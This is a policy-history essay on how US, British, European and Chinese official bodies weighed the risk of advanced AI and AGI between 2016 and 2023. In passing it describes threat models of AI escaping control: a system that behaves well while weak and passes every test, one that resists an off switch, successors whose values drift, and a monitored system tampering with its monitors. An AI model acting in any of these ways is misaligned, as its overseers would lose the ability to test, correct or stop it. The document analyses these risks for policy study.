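The National Science and Technology Council published the report on 12 October 2016. The report described a "broad chasm" between the narrow systems of the day and General AI, its usual term for AGI. The Council also described the intelligence explosion and the fear that people might lose control of their future or even become extinct. In a footnote, it said explosive growth was far from certain and suggested that machines might keep improving gradually after they passed human intelligence.

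The Council's Committee on Technology concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It considered it prudent to pay some attention to the possibility, but said the concerns should not be the main driver of AI policy. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* quoted the "little impact" sentence on the day the report was released.

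The Committee's assessment was fuller than the AAAI panel's because it included reasons and a rough date. In a covering letter, Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed broad human intelligence in the next 20 years.

None of the report's 23 recommendations mentions superintelligence. Three are about monitoring progress in AI. Another is for AI and safety professionals to work towards a mature field of AI safety engineering, and one is for steady growth in basic and long-term AI research. A companion plan covered federal research priorities.

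President Obama took a similar position in an interview with Wired the same month, which MIRI quotes. He said general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He also saw "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. He said that if people could see it coming over three or five decades, their children or grandchildren would be able to "figure it out".

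### The argument in four steps

The Council did not set out its case as a formal argument, but together with its advice on monitoring it amounts to four premises:

1. AGI is at least decades away.
2. The right policies for the near and medium term are almost the same whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified.
3. Work on present risks, with some research on longer-term ones, builds the capacity that governments and researchers will need later.
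4. Officials can monitor milestones, so they will have warning as AGI approaches.

If the second premise is true, officials hardly need to decide whether the fears are justified. But that premise depends on the others, because if AGI might arrive within ten years, or without warning, a government that believed in the danger would start some preparations that a sceptical government would consider a waste of money.

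### Whether AGI was decades away

The Council's own report contains some of the best evidence against the first premise. A footnote gives the range of expert opinion on when AGI will arrive as 2030 to "centuries from now", and 2030 was fourteen years away. The Council also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, which estimated an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. It is hard to give AGI an even chance within 24 years and also call it "very unlikely" within 20.

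In another footnote, the Council cited a review that found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. This gives equal reason to distrust predictions that AGI is close and confident predictions that it is far away. The Council also reported that progress since 2010 had surprised AI experts. On one image-recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with a human error rate of 5%.

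The Council could reply that AI researchers had long been too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most of them put AGI within about twenty years. Leading researchers also told officials in 2016 that they saw no clear path to AGI. This evidence made "decades away" a reasonable best guess, but it did not justify "very unlikely", because researchers who had been too optimistic in the past could still be too pessimistic in 2016.

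Even an accurate forecast that advanced AI was several decades away would not have shown that governments could wait, because that also depended on how long preparations would take. In 2016, nobody knew how long it would take to solve alignment. Stuart Russell later made the same point using the example of an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069.

### Which policies would have differed

A useful way to test the second premise is to look at how the government would learn what companies were building. The Council recommended that industry "work with government" to keep it updated on progress, including the likelihood of reaching milestones soon. The arrangement was voluntary, and companies could decide how much to disclose.

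Congress could instead have required any company training an unusually powerful AI system to notify the government first, explain the system's purpose and let government experts test it. Whether that law would be the right policy depends on whether the fears about advanced AI are justified. If they are not, the law would delay products and expose trade secrets, and its only benefit would be finding whatever present faults the tests happened to catch, so officials might reasonably prefer the voluntary arrangement. If the fears are justified, officials most need information from the company least willing to provide it, and the law begins to seem worth the delays and the exposed secrets.

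Bill Hibbard, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2003 for neglecting politics, argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) that people are entitled to know what every advanced AI system is for and how it works. He accepted that openness might teach "bad guys" how to build dangerous systems, but he argued that respectable companies could also hide wrongdoing in secret software, as Volkswagen had done to cheat emissions tests. He therefore wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems, with an effort similar to the one it made for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

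Hibbard's reasons were more political than MIRI's. He expected that people would be able to buy intelligence and use it to make more money, until a few minds were far more intelligent than everyone else's. Ordinary people would not understand the language those minds used to discuss policy, and would have no part in the most important decisions. He also worried about how machines might manipulate people who had learned to talk by talking to machines.

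Hibbard's complaint about the report was partly unfair. He objected to its remark that many people had compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing, because he thought AI should be compared to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. But that remark comes from a passage on AI's public benefits, and the Council mentioned human extinction a few pages earlier. He also suspected that officials had understated the impact to avoid alarming the public, but gave no evidence. He did not discuss the "little impact" sentence. Still, he expected far more from AI than the Council did and wanted different policies immediately, which counts against the second premise.

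The Council also argued for more public funding of AI research, partly because it would speed up progress. It quoted Jason Furman, the chairman of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, as saying that his biggest worry about AI was that "we do not have enough of [it]". Someone who believed that AI was advancing faster than researchers could make it safe would want to fund safety research first, or at least tie increases in AI funding to increases in safety funding.

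In the Council's defence, hardly anyone had asked for more, so the second premise was nearly right when judged against the requests officials received. Bostrom and Goodfellow wanted research, Soares opposed broad regulation, and the Council reported a general consensus among commenters that broad regulation of AI research would be inadvisable. A law about "unusually powerful" systems would also have needed a definition of them, and nobody had agreed on one in 2016.

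MIRI welcomed the report, calling the result "very promising" and the policy recommendations on AGI reasonable. It also highlighted the Council's support for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage their challenges. This reaction makes it harder to argue that the Council ignored what alignment researchers were asking for. Part of MIRI's praise, however, was for the White House discussing AGI's impact at all, and it hoped a deeper conversation would follow.

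### Whether present work prepares for later risks

Some direct evidence supports the third premise. Two of Bostrom's four research problems, supervising a system with little feedback and stopping it from exploiting the wording of its objective, also appear in the cleaning-robot paper. Researchers concerned about superintelligence and engineers who wanted a reliable household robot therefore had separate reasons to fund the same work. Amodei had recommended starting with current systems for similar reasons.

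The cleaning-robot list leaves out Bostrom's problem of interruption. A robot that cannot understand what an off switch does has no reason to stop anyone from using it, so this problem becomes serious only as systems become more capable. A programme limited to faults in current products could easily neglect it.

Andrew Critch of MIRI raised a related objection in his submission. Machine-learning researchers often find it faster to build a system and see what happens than to work out in advance how it will behave. In a passage MIRI quotes, Critch warned that nobody should approach superintelligent machines this way. He wanted researchers to develop a theory for reasoning about such a machine before running it, even in tests. He also wanted them to adopt the habits of computer security, where experts spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems.

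Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told the Pittsburgh workshop that the best way to prevent unintended outcomes was to list as many bad ones as possible and write tests to rule them out. The Council's example was photo-captioning software that labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla", although it had been accurate on a high percentage of photos. More tests on faces might have caught this. But testers can only look for failures they have thought of, and a system that behaves well while it is weak may pass every test, as Yudkowsky had argued ten years earlier.

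Some work on present risks helps with later ones more than other work does. The Council grouped security, privacy and safety together as risks to work on now. Learning to protect medical records does little to help control a superintelligent machine, but learning to prove that a self-driving car is safe might help more. The Council's recommendation that agencies hire technical experts also deserves some credit, because those experts could have worked on advanced AI if their superiors had asked them to. The premise is therefore partly true, but nobody in 2016 could say how much of the later problem the present work would address.

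### Whether governments would get a warning

Yudkowsky attacked the idea behind the fourth premise a year later, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that a fire alarm warns people that there may be a fire and also lets them leave without embarrassment, because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it.

Yudkowsky cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors sat in the room and ignored it, only 10% of students did. He expected warning signs of AGI but no equivalent of a fire alarm, since respected experts would still say after each advance that AGI was far away.

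Yudkowsky also doubted that the people closest to a technology would know when it was about to work. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew in 1903. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw the first one three years later. These cases show that a technology can succeed within a few years of experts doubting it, whereas Obama had imagined decades of warning. They don't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose them for the experts' mistakes.

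The National Science and Technology Council wanted its AI subcommittee to report regularly to senior officials on the state of the technology, especially on milestones. Its members would therefore have had a duty to report warning signs that individuals might be too embarrassed to mention. But the Council did not say what the government should do when AI reached a milestone. It also told the subcommittee to update the list of milestones as knowledge advanced and expert consensus changed. That is sensible for a forecast, but it means that experts could respond to each milestone by deciding that it had not been a sign of AGI after all.

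The Council also thought that monitoring AI research might become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. In 2016, academics and these laboratories published most basic research, so anyone could follow it.

### The three signs of approaching AGI

At the workshops and related meetings, officials asked researchers how a government could recognise that AGI was approaching. The researchers gave three kinds of answer, and the Council provided an example of each. The examples are specific enough to compare with the AI systems of 2025–26.

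| Sign suggested in 2016 | The Council's example | Position in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at broader, less structured tasks | A robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning | Broad success at tasks on a computer, but no clear equivalent in housework |
| One method replacing several | A single method for applications that used to need different ones | Largely reached |
| Solving a specific problem such as transfer learning | A model that learns to translate English into Spanish, then quickly learns to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry | Reached for language |

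Transfer learning means using what a system learned from one task to learn another faster. The general-purpose language models of 2025–26 can translate between many pairs of languages, write poetry in Russian and write computer programs, usually needing only an instruction to switch tasks. Developers also use closely related neural networks to process text, images and sound, which once required separate methods. GPT-3 had already shown much of the transfer between tasks in 2020, four years after the report.

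The housecleaning robot is a less useful test than it seems, because cleaning a house requires hands, balance and reliable movement as well as intelligence. A system without a body might do dangerous things long before any robot can clean a house, so a government that waited for this milestone could have missed the changes that mattered most. Models have made a great deal of progress on the broader test, success at less structured tasks, though they still make mistakes that a competent person would not.

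As Yudkowsky had roughly predicted, these signs did not settle the argument about AGI. Some researchers took the new language models as evidence that AGI was close, while others thought the models lacked something essential. But Yudkowsky was not entirely right that there would be no alarm. The release of ChatGPT brought advanced AI to the attention of many people who had never considered it, and public discussion of the risk grew quickly in 2023. This warning came from a company's product after the technology had already spread, rather than from an official monitoring a list of milestones.

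### What remains disputed about AGI dates

In 2026, forecasts of AGI still differ by decades. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Someone who defines AGI as a system that can do the work people do at a computer will give an earlier date than someone who also requires it to repair a boiler. People also disagree about how much a high test score shows about a system's abilities, because a system can solve very hard, well-defined problems and still fail at a long project with unclear goals. Another dispute is whether larger models and more computing power will remove the remaining weaknesses or researchers will need new ideas.

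The twenty years in Holdren and Smith's letter end in October 2036, so their forecast could still prove correct, but one of the reasons behind it no longer holds. The Council had explained in a footnote that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, which made it infeasible to generalise a single solution into broadly intelligent behaviour. Within a few years, developers were using one kind of model for translation, programming and essay writing.

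## What British and European official texts said about AGI

The European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) was a draft resolution dated 31 May 2016, written for the Legal Affairs Committee by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg. Most of it concerned liability for injuries caused by robots, a register of advanced robots and a new European agency. But one recital, a lettered reason at the start of the text, stated that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". It added that unless people prepared, they might lose the ability to control what they had created, and perhaps also to decide their own future and "to ensure the survival of the species".

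The resolution that Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017 kept little of this. The recital in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) mentions only "a possibility that in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". It no longer mentions a timescale of a few decades, loss of control or the survival of the species. The vote was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in its legislative database.

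Whoever edited Delvaux's draft seems to have disliked speculation of any kind, hopeful or gloomy, and not just worries about AGI. The cuts also removed a passage about the prospect of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term and another that allowed for robots that might one day become self-aware.

Parliament's final requests to the European Commission were broader than Delvaux's, but members had removed her best explanation of why such requests were needed. She had asked for research programmes whose results could be checked in the short term. In the adopted text, members asked the Commission and member states to stimulate research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities" and to start a public dialogue as soon as possible. They also called it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". A Commission official who read only this version could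 have thought that funding a study of robots and pensions would meet the request for research.

The demand for control is hard to interpret for the same reason. In the same paragraph, members wanted robots to complement human abilities and worried that children and elderly people would become emotionally attached to them, so they may have been thinking mainly of care homes. Calling control essential also doesn't give owners a way to keep control of machines that act too fast for them to step in, which Wiener had worried about.

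Both recitals mention the subject without assessing it. Delvaux's came closer, since it gave a rough date and a reason for concern, but her draft examined neither. The resolution was only a request, because Parliament generally has to ask the Commission to propose a law.

### The expert group's draft

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from companies, universities, trade unions, consumer organisations and other bodies. Its first task was to write voluntary ethics guidelines. The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines* on 18 December 2018. A chapter on critical concerns covers identification without consent, AI systems that pass for human, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons, and ends with a section on "potential longer-term concerns".

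The group called these concerns speculative. Their probability might "from today's perspective be very low", but the harm could in some cases be very high. It gave three examples:

- artificial consciousness, meaning AI systems that have subjective experiences
- artificial moral agents, which reach their own moral judgements and act on them
- AGI that improves itself repeatedly without supervision

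A footnote explains how self-improving AGI might go wrong. Such a system could develop a more powerful successor, which could develop another. Even if the designers had carefully given the original system human values, nothing would guarantee that those values survived each redesign. This combines Good's intelligence explosion with the alignment problem, and it is far more exact than anything in either version of the Parliament's resolution.

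The group then made a common argument about unlikely disasters, that a small chance of very great harm justifies some effort. It proposed to "invest resources" in reducing uncertainty about long-term risks. It wanted AGI research to respect safety conditions but did not ask for limits on it.

The group compared long-term risks to "black swans", which it defined as events so rare that scientific methods cannot compute their probability. But if nobody can compute the probability, it is hard to see how anyone knows that it is very low. A sceptic could also ask why governments should spend money on this possible disaster rather than on any other imaginable one. The best answer is in the group's footnote on self-improvement, which gives a specific reason to expect trouble from AGI.

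Listing AGI alongside conscious machines probably also made AGI easier to dismiss, since readers who found conscious machines ridiculous could reject all three examples together. The group thought conscious AI might suffer and might need rights, which is a serious moral question, but a system does not have to be conscious to escape human control.

In the draft's passage on human oversight, the group wanted AI systems to keep behaving as intended "when feedback signals become sparser". This closely resembles the first of the four research problems Bostrom had put to the White House in 2016, but the group applied it to any AI product and did not connect it with AGI.

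The longer-term section amounts to a short assessment, with a view on probability and harm, a mechanism and a recommendation. The group did not fully stand behind it. In a notice above the section, the members wrote that it had been "highly controversial", that they had not agreed how far the issues it raised were a concern, and that they wanted the public's opinion.

### The case for taking it out

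Public consultation did not settle the group's disagreement about AGI, because commenters were split in much the same way as the members. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group, wrote in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the comments contradicted each other most blatantly on AGI and artificial moral agents.

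The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with offices in Washington and Brussels that did not belong to the group, was among those who wanted the section removed. Its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe the concerns as so speculative that they are "closer to science fiction than science". The think tank quoted Max Versace, the head of a robotics company, who thought an AI scientist was as likely to build Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, as somebody was to build the space station accidentally out of Lego.

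Versace's comparison doesn't address the case in the group's footnote, which was about a system whose designers had been careful and had succeeded. It would be a good reply to someone who feared that AGI might appear by accident. But people built the space station deliberately, over many years, and Smuha noted that several research laboratories inside and outside Europe were trying to build AGI.

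The think tank had a better point about balance. It objected to the draft's overall negative tone, which it thought would make the public less willing to accept AI and so slow its adoption. It said that if the group insisted on keeping unlikely harms, it should add a section on the long-term benefits of advances that nobody could yet foresee. The group had no obvious reason to speculate only about harms.

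Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher and a member of the group, had made a more philosophical case in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. He accepted that true AI was logically possible but called it "utterly implausible", since nobody knew how to begin engineering it. He also thought fear of superintelligence distracted people from real evils. His point about engineering was fair in 2016, when leading researchers were telling the White House much the same. But it was an argument about what people knew at the time, and the group had asked only for funding to improve that knowledge.

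### Metzinger's account and the final footnote

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz was the group's best-known defender of the section. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* what he and other members told them about the negotiations. Metzinger conceded that the long-term scenarios were very unlikely but did not think the group should ignore them. According to the article, Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document.

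Klöver and Fanta's main claim is that industry weakened the guidelines. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. Industry representatives then pressed to have that phrase removed from the whole document. AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* counts 24 business representatives among the 52 members, against 17 academics and 5 people from civil society, so the complaint is at least plausible.

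It does not explain what happened to AGI. The two people said to have threatened to leave over long-term risks were academics who worked on ethics, although Klöver and Fanta point out that Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google. Smuha also recalled that on the most controversial points, including AGI, the divisions among members often "did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". She added that most members agreed that it was important to assess long-term risks in general, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were real examples of such risks.

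Metzinger had lost an argument and was publicly criticising the result, while Smuha had coordinated the work and had some reason to present it as a success. They still agree that the dispute was bitter, and Smuha wrote that it lasted until the final hour of the last meeting before the group adopted the guidelines. That meeting took place on 18 and 19 March 2019. Neither account gives Dignum's or Floridi's version of the alleged threat, so the allegation comes from one side only.

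The group's rules gave such a threat some force. Members were to agree by consensus and vote only if that failed, and any member could refuse to sign and publish a dissent instead. Because the group wanted a unanimous document, a few determined members could block a passage that many others were willing to accept. In the end, all the members signed.

The Commission presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The main text kept a short paragraph on potential longer-term concerns, which called for regular assessments of them but named none. According to a footnote, some members considered AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence possible examples of long-term risks, while many others considered them unrealistic. The guidelines no longer included the explanation of how self-improvement might destroy alignment or the proposal to invest resources. Klöver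 and Fanta wrote that the section on long-term risks had "disappeared completely", leaving only a footnote, which slightly overstates the change because the short paragraph remained.

Metzinger harshly criticised the guidelines in an article for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. Extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* include his complaint that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks" and his view that they were still the best in the world on the subject. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped him prepare text for the guidelines without success, was also disappointed. "Ignore" overstates it, since the footnote and the short paragraph remained, but readers could learn from them only that experts disagreed about AGI and got no help in deciding who was right.

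### Two parliamentary reports in London

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016, the same day as the White House report. The committee thought it too early to regulate the whole field, but wanted careful scrutiny of AI's ethical, legal and social effects to begin at once. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science. One of the commission's duties would have been to advise the government on any regulation needed to limit the progress of AI.

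That last duty went further than anything MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute had asked the White House for. But the committee was not making a judgement about AGI, and it did not say what sort of progress might need a limit. A standing commission could have chosen to take up advanced AI risk. The government later created an AI Council to advise it and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which worked on the trustworthy use of data and AI.

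A House of Lords select committee on AI published its report, *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?*, in April 2018. The committee distinguished general AI from the systems then in use and wrote mostly about the latter. Many AI researchers told the committee that the public viewed AI too negatively, and blamed Hollywood and sensational journalism. The committee proposed five principles for a code of conduct, the fifth of which was that AI systems should not be given the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

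The fifth principle covers a self-guided missile or a program that runs financial scams as well as it covers superintelligence, though it sounds as if it was written for superintelligence. It also assumes that people decide which powers a machine has, whereas alignment researchers were worried about powers that a capable system might acquire without anyone granting them. The report counts as a mention of the subject. Its most lasting effect on policy was the peers' opinion that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", which the government was still quoting three years later.

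### The National AI Strategy

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, is mainly a plan for economic growth. In its opening pages, the government promised to make Britain a "global AI superpower" with the most pro-innovation regulation in the world. The strategy also contains the clearest statement about advanced AI risk in a British or European government text of the period. In a section on long-term development, the government wrote that it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes this would mean for the country and the world.

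The government used alignment researchers' term, "non-aligned", and so described the danger as an AI system with the wrong goals, whereas the Lords' witnesses had talked about films and the Center for Data Innovation about Skynet. The sentence does not mention extinction or loss of control, and "unforeseeable changes" is a mild phrase for either.

In a longer passage near the start, the drafters were cautious about AGI. They began with the field's repeated, unfulfilled promises of human-level machines in about twenty years. They admitted that AGI might seem like science fiction, and gave priority to the economic and social effects of existing systems. They then took a "firm stance" that the government should watch the technology's development, take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer AI in a peaceful, "human-aligned" direction.

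The drafters also wrote that AI could transform society "long before any system 'wakes up'". That phrase revives the idea that the danger begins when machines become conscious, which Soares had rejected in his submission to the White House. One drafter appears to have known the alignment literature well and another not, though a single official could have written the whole text.

The 2016 White House report gave reasons for setting the worry aside. The British government reached a more worried conclusion in its strategy but explained much less of its reasoning. The strategy does not estimate the probability of catastrophe or when AGI might arrive, and it does not describe how an AGI might escape control. It is the less thorough assessment of the two, but alignment researchers preferred it because its conclusion was closer to their own view.

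### Actions 9 and 10

The government listed ten actions for governing AI, and the last two concern long-term risk. Those two also seem to appear, in different words, in a summary table at the front of the strategy.

| | In the list of ten actions | In the summary table | Timing in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 9 | Coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks accurately | Establish medium- and long-term horizon scanning to make government more aware of AI safety | Next 6 months |
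| Action 10 | Find out, together with national security and defence bodies and leading researchers, how to foresee catastrophic risks and prevent them | Find out, with the same groups, what the public sector can do to advance AI safely and mitigate catastrophic risks | Next 12 months and beyond |

Under Action 9, the Office for AI, a small unit responsible for AI policy across government, would get departments to assess the risk from AGI together. The government gave two examples of this work. One was to find out how much technical expertise it had, since officials need to be able to judge claims about AGI to assess the risk. The other was to consider the value of research infrastructure, which could include the expensive computers needed to study large models. The stated purpose of a separate review of Britain's computing needs was innovation and commercial use.

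The summary table gives a less demanding version, horizon scanning, which is the civil service term for watching for future developments. A small team could do that by reading papers and circulating a newsletter, whereas an accurate assessment would have to reach a conclusion. If the table describes the same action, a department could have met the six-month target without deciding how dangerous AGI was.

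Action 10 changes in a similar way. In the list, the government aims to learn how to "anticipate and prevent" catastrophic risks, but in the table it aims to learn how to "mitigate" them while advancing AI safely. Preventing a catastrophe could mean not building a system, whereas the table's wording implies that AI will advance. In both versions, the government promised only to understand what could be done about these risks. It did not define "catastrophic", so the term would cover an attack on the power grid with AI tools as well as a loss of control.

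With both actions, the government mostly committed itself to an assessment it had not yet made. The section gives no budget or staff numbers for either action, though the state already paid the salaries of the Office for AI's team.

Other promises in the same section are harder to classify. The government wanted a "more precise and timely" way to monitor progress in AI, and intended central departments and the security services to treat both narrow and more general AI as a "top-level security issue". It also mentioned its powers under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block the sale of sensitive companies and technology. The Act is binding, but the stated purpose was to deal with a "small number of potentially concerning actors". It was not designed for cases like a British laboratory building a dangerous AGI with British money.

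### Where the sentence came from

The strategy does not identify who proposed the sentence about non-aligned AGI. The Office for AI published the document, and the government thanked the AI Council, which had called for a national strategy in January 2021 and, with the Alan Turing Institute, had surveyed people working in AI. Ministers Kwasi Kwarteng and Nadine Dorries signed the foreword, which does not mention AGI. Dorries had been culture secretary for about a week, so her signature is weak evidence of who shaped the contents.

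The British government document said that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field", and in support it linked to an *MIT Technology Review* article called *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell had written the article five years earlier, in November 2016, as a reply to Oren Etzioni, who had told the first White House workshop that AGI could wait. The link shows that somebody involved in the drafting knew Dafoe and Russell's argument, but not that either of them lobbied for the sentence.

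The strategy's Action 9 and its promise of better monitoring also cover much the same ground as two proposals from the same year: *Future Proof*, by Ord and others, and Whittlestone and Clark's paper on monitoring AI. The drafters may have taken these ideas from the proposals, heard them from the same people in meetings, or arrived at them independently, since any official worried about AGI would soon notice that the government knew little about it.

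Advanced AI risk became a prestigious subject in 2023, so people who worked in or around government have an incentive to remember their part as larger than it was. A memo, email or earlier draft from 2021 would be much better evidence than a later recollection. The published strategy supports a more modest conclusion, that officials had received the case for concern in writing and ministers were willing to put their names to it.

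### What followed in July 2022

The government had promised a white paper on AI regulation for early 2022. In July it published a shorter policy paper instead, *Establishing a Pro-Innovation Approach to Regulating AI*, together with an AI Action Plan on carrying out the strategy. It did not publish the white paper until March 2023.

Under the policy paper, existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and communications, would apply six general principles to AI in their own fields. The first was to make sure that people use AI safely. The government wanted regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical or low risks". AGI was still hypothetical in 2022, so this implied that regulators should not concentrate on it, although the government had promised ten months earlier to take non-aligned AGI seriously.

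This is less contradictory than it seems, because a medicines regulator has no particular ability to judge whether an AGI would keep its designers' goals, and actions 9 and 10 had given that work to the Office for AI and the security services. The arrangement could have worked if those bodies had the authority to act on their findings. But the Office for AI had no powers over developers, and the regulators that did have legal powers had been told to focus on other matters. The arrangement also left a gap for general-purpose models, which don't fall within any single regulator's field.

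Actions 9 and 10 are best judged by whether they produced an assessment that people outside government could examine. The AI Action Plan was meant to track delivery of the whole strategy, not to assess how likely an AGI was to escape control. Some of the work may have been done in private, particularly on national security. In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, the government published a paper that discussed loss of control at length. This was two years after the strategy and eleven months after ChatGPT's release.

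## The concerns governments put first: competition and AI ethics

The British government's promise to take non-aligned AGI seriously was unusual. Most governments that wrote about AI before 2023 wanted either to lead in a technology that might bring wealth and military power, or to stop AI systems from discriminating, invading privacy and causing accidents. Officials with either aim wrote about "safety" and "control", but these words are easy to misread. "Safety" usually meant that a system worked reliably, and "control" could mean independence from foreign suppliers.

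### China's development plan

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Under the plan, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China would keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan is state policy, addressed to ministries and provinces.

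The State Council also wanted the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". It listed changes in employment, violations of privacy and difficulties in international relations among the problems AI might cause. By 2025 China was to have "AI security assessment and control capabilities", along with its first AI laws and ethical norms. Supervisors would monitor algorithms from design to use, and evaluate AI systems for complexity, risk, uncertainty and interpretability (how far people can understand why a system does what it does).

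The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in Chinese technology policy "controllable" often means that foreign companies can't cut off or tamper with a product. So this probably wasn't a programme for controlling advanced AI, though someone who knows the alignment literature could read it as one. The State Council also said officials should concentrate on employment in the near term and on "social ethics" in the long term.

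The State Council wanted China to study "major international common problems such as robot alienation and safety supervision", but it didn't define "robot alienation". The Chinese term for alienation, *yihua*, can describe something becoming foreign or hostile to the people who made it, so the State Council may have meant robots turning against humans. *Yihua* is also the usual translation of Marx's term for workers' estrangement from their work. If the first reading is right, this two-word phrase is a brief mention of advanced AI risk by one of the most powerful governments in the world.

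Elsewhere, the State Council asked for breakthroughs in systems that combine human and machine thinking, in which "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The passage includes no safety condition for this goal.

### The American security commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. The *Preface* to its report says its task was to make recommendations to the President and Congress, so the report is advice, not a statement of policy. The chair was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

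The final report, published in March 2021, is 756 pages long. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, the 15 commissioners called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment". Defense One (2021) reported that they wanted the Defense Department alone to spend at least $8 billion a year on research and development.

The commissioners almost certainly knew about the argument about advanced AI. They included Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI panel; Andrew Moore, who had spoken about safety at the 2016 workshop in Pittsburgh; and Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

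NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* discusses progress towards AGI under the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". The commission observed that AI systems so far had "narrow and deep competencies" and differed fundamentally from people. It listed greater generality as a research frontier, alongside teamwork between humans and machines and running AI on small devices, and a footnote described the inability to generalise beyond narrow tasks as a limitation of machine learning. The commission thus treated greater generality as a research goal, whereas alignment researchers also saw it as a source of danger. It admitted that forecasting was difficult, and that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems that wrote text "almost indistinguishable from human prose", citing the GPT-3 paper.

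NSCAI's main reason for making AI safe, given in the summary of its *Chapter 7*, was that if AI systems behave unpredictably or fail to work as designed, leaders won't adopt them, operators won't use them and Congress won't fund them. The commission recommended more research on robustness, a new approach to testing, designs that limit the consequences of a failure, and a full-time senior official for responsible AI in each national security agency. At the time only the Defense Department had one. These proposals were substantial, and some would help with a more capable system. But the need for adoption gives no reason to hold back a system that performs well in every test and has the wrong goals, because leaders would be happy to adopt it.

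The same limit appears in a footnote on monitoring, where the commission warned that tools for monitoring an AI system need protection because they might create openings for "external espionage or tampering". Alignment researchers also worried about tampering by the monitored system itself.

Defense One reported that the commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but wanted humans to make decisions about using nuclear weapons and wanted talks with Russia and China about stability in a crisis. *Future Proof* makes a similar nuclear recommendation, and both recommendations concern weapons rather than AGI.

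### Whether competition made the risk worse

The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* compared the commission's warnings about China to Cold War claims of a weapons gap. It also objected that money for medical research or climate change would go to military technology instead. In *AI and National Security*, Hendrix interviewed Lucy Suchman, a scholar of military technology who had listed six premises she thought the commission had left unexamined.

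Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge had already argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that a race would encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and that even talk of a race could make countries less willing to cooperate. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen similarly argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that a growing sense of an arms race might discourage safety precautions and increase investment in autonomous weapons, whether or not one country's lead was dangerous in itself. They drew on Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's distinction between accidents, misuse and "structural" risks. Structural risks arise when AI changes the situation in which governments and companies make decisions, and they can cause harm even if nobody misuses AI and no machine malfunctions.

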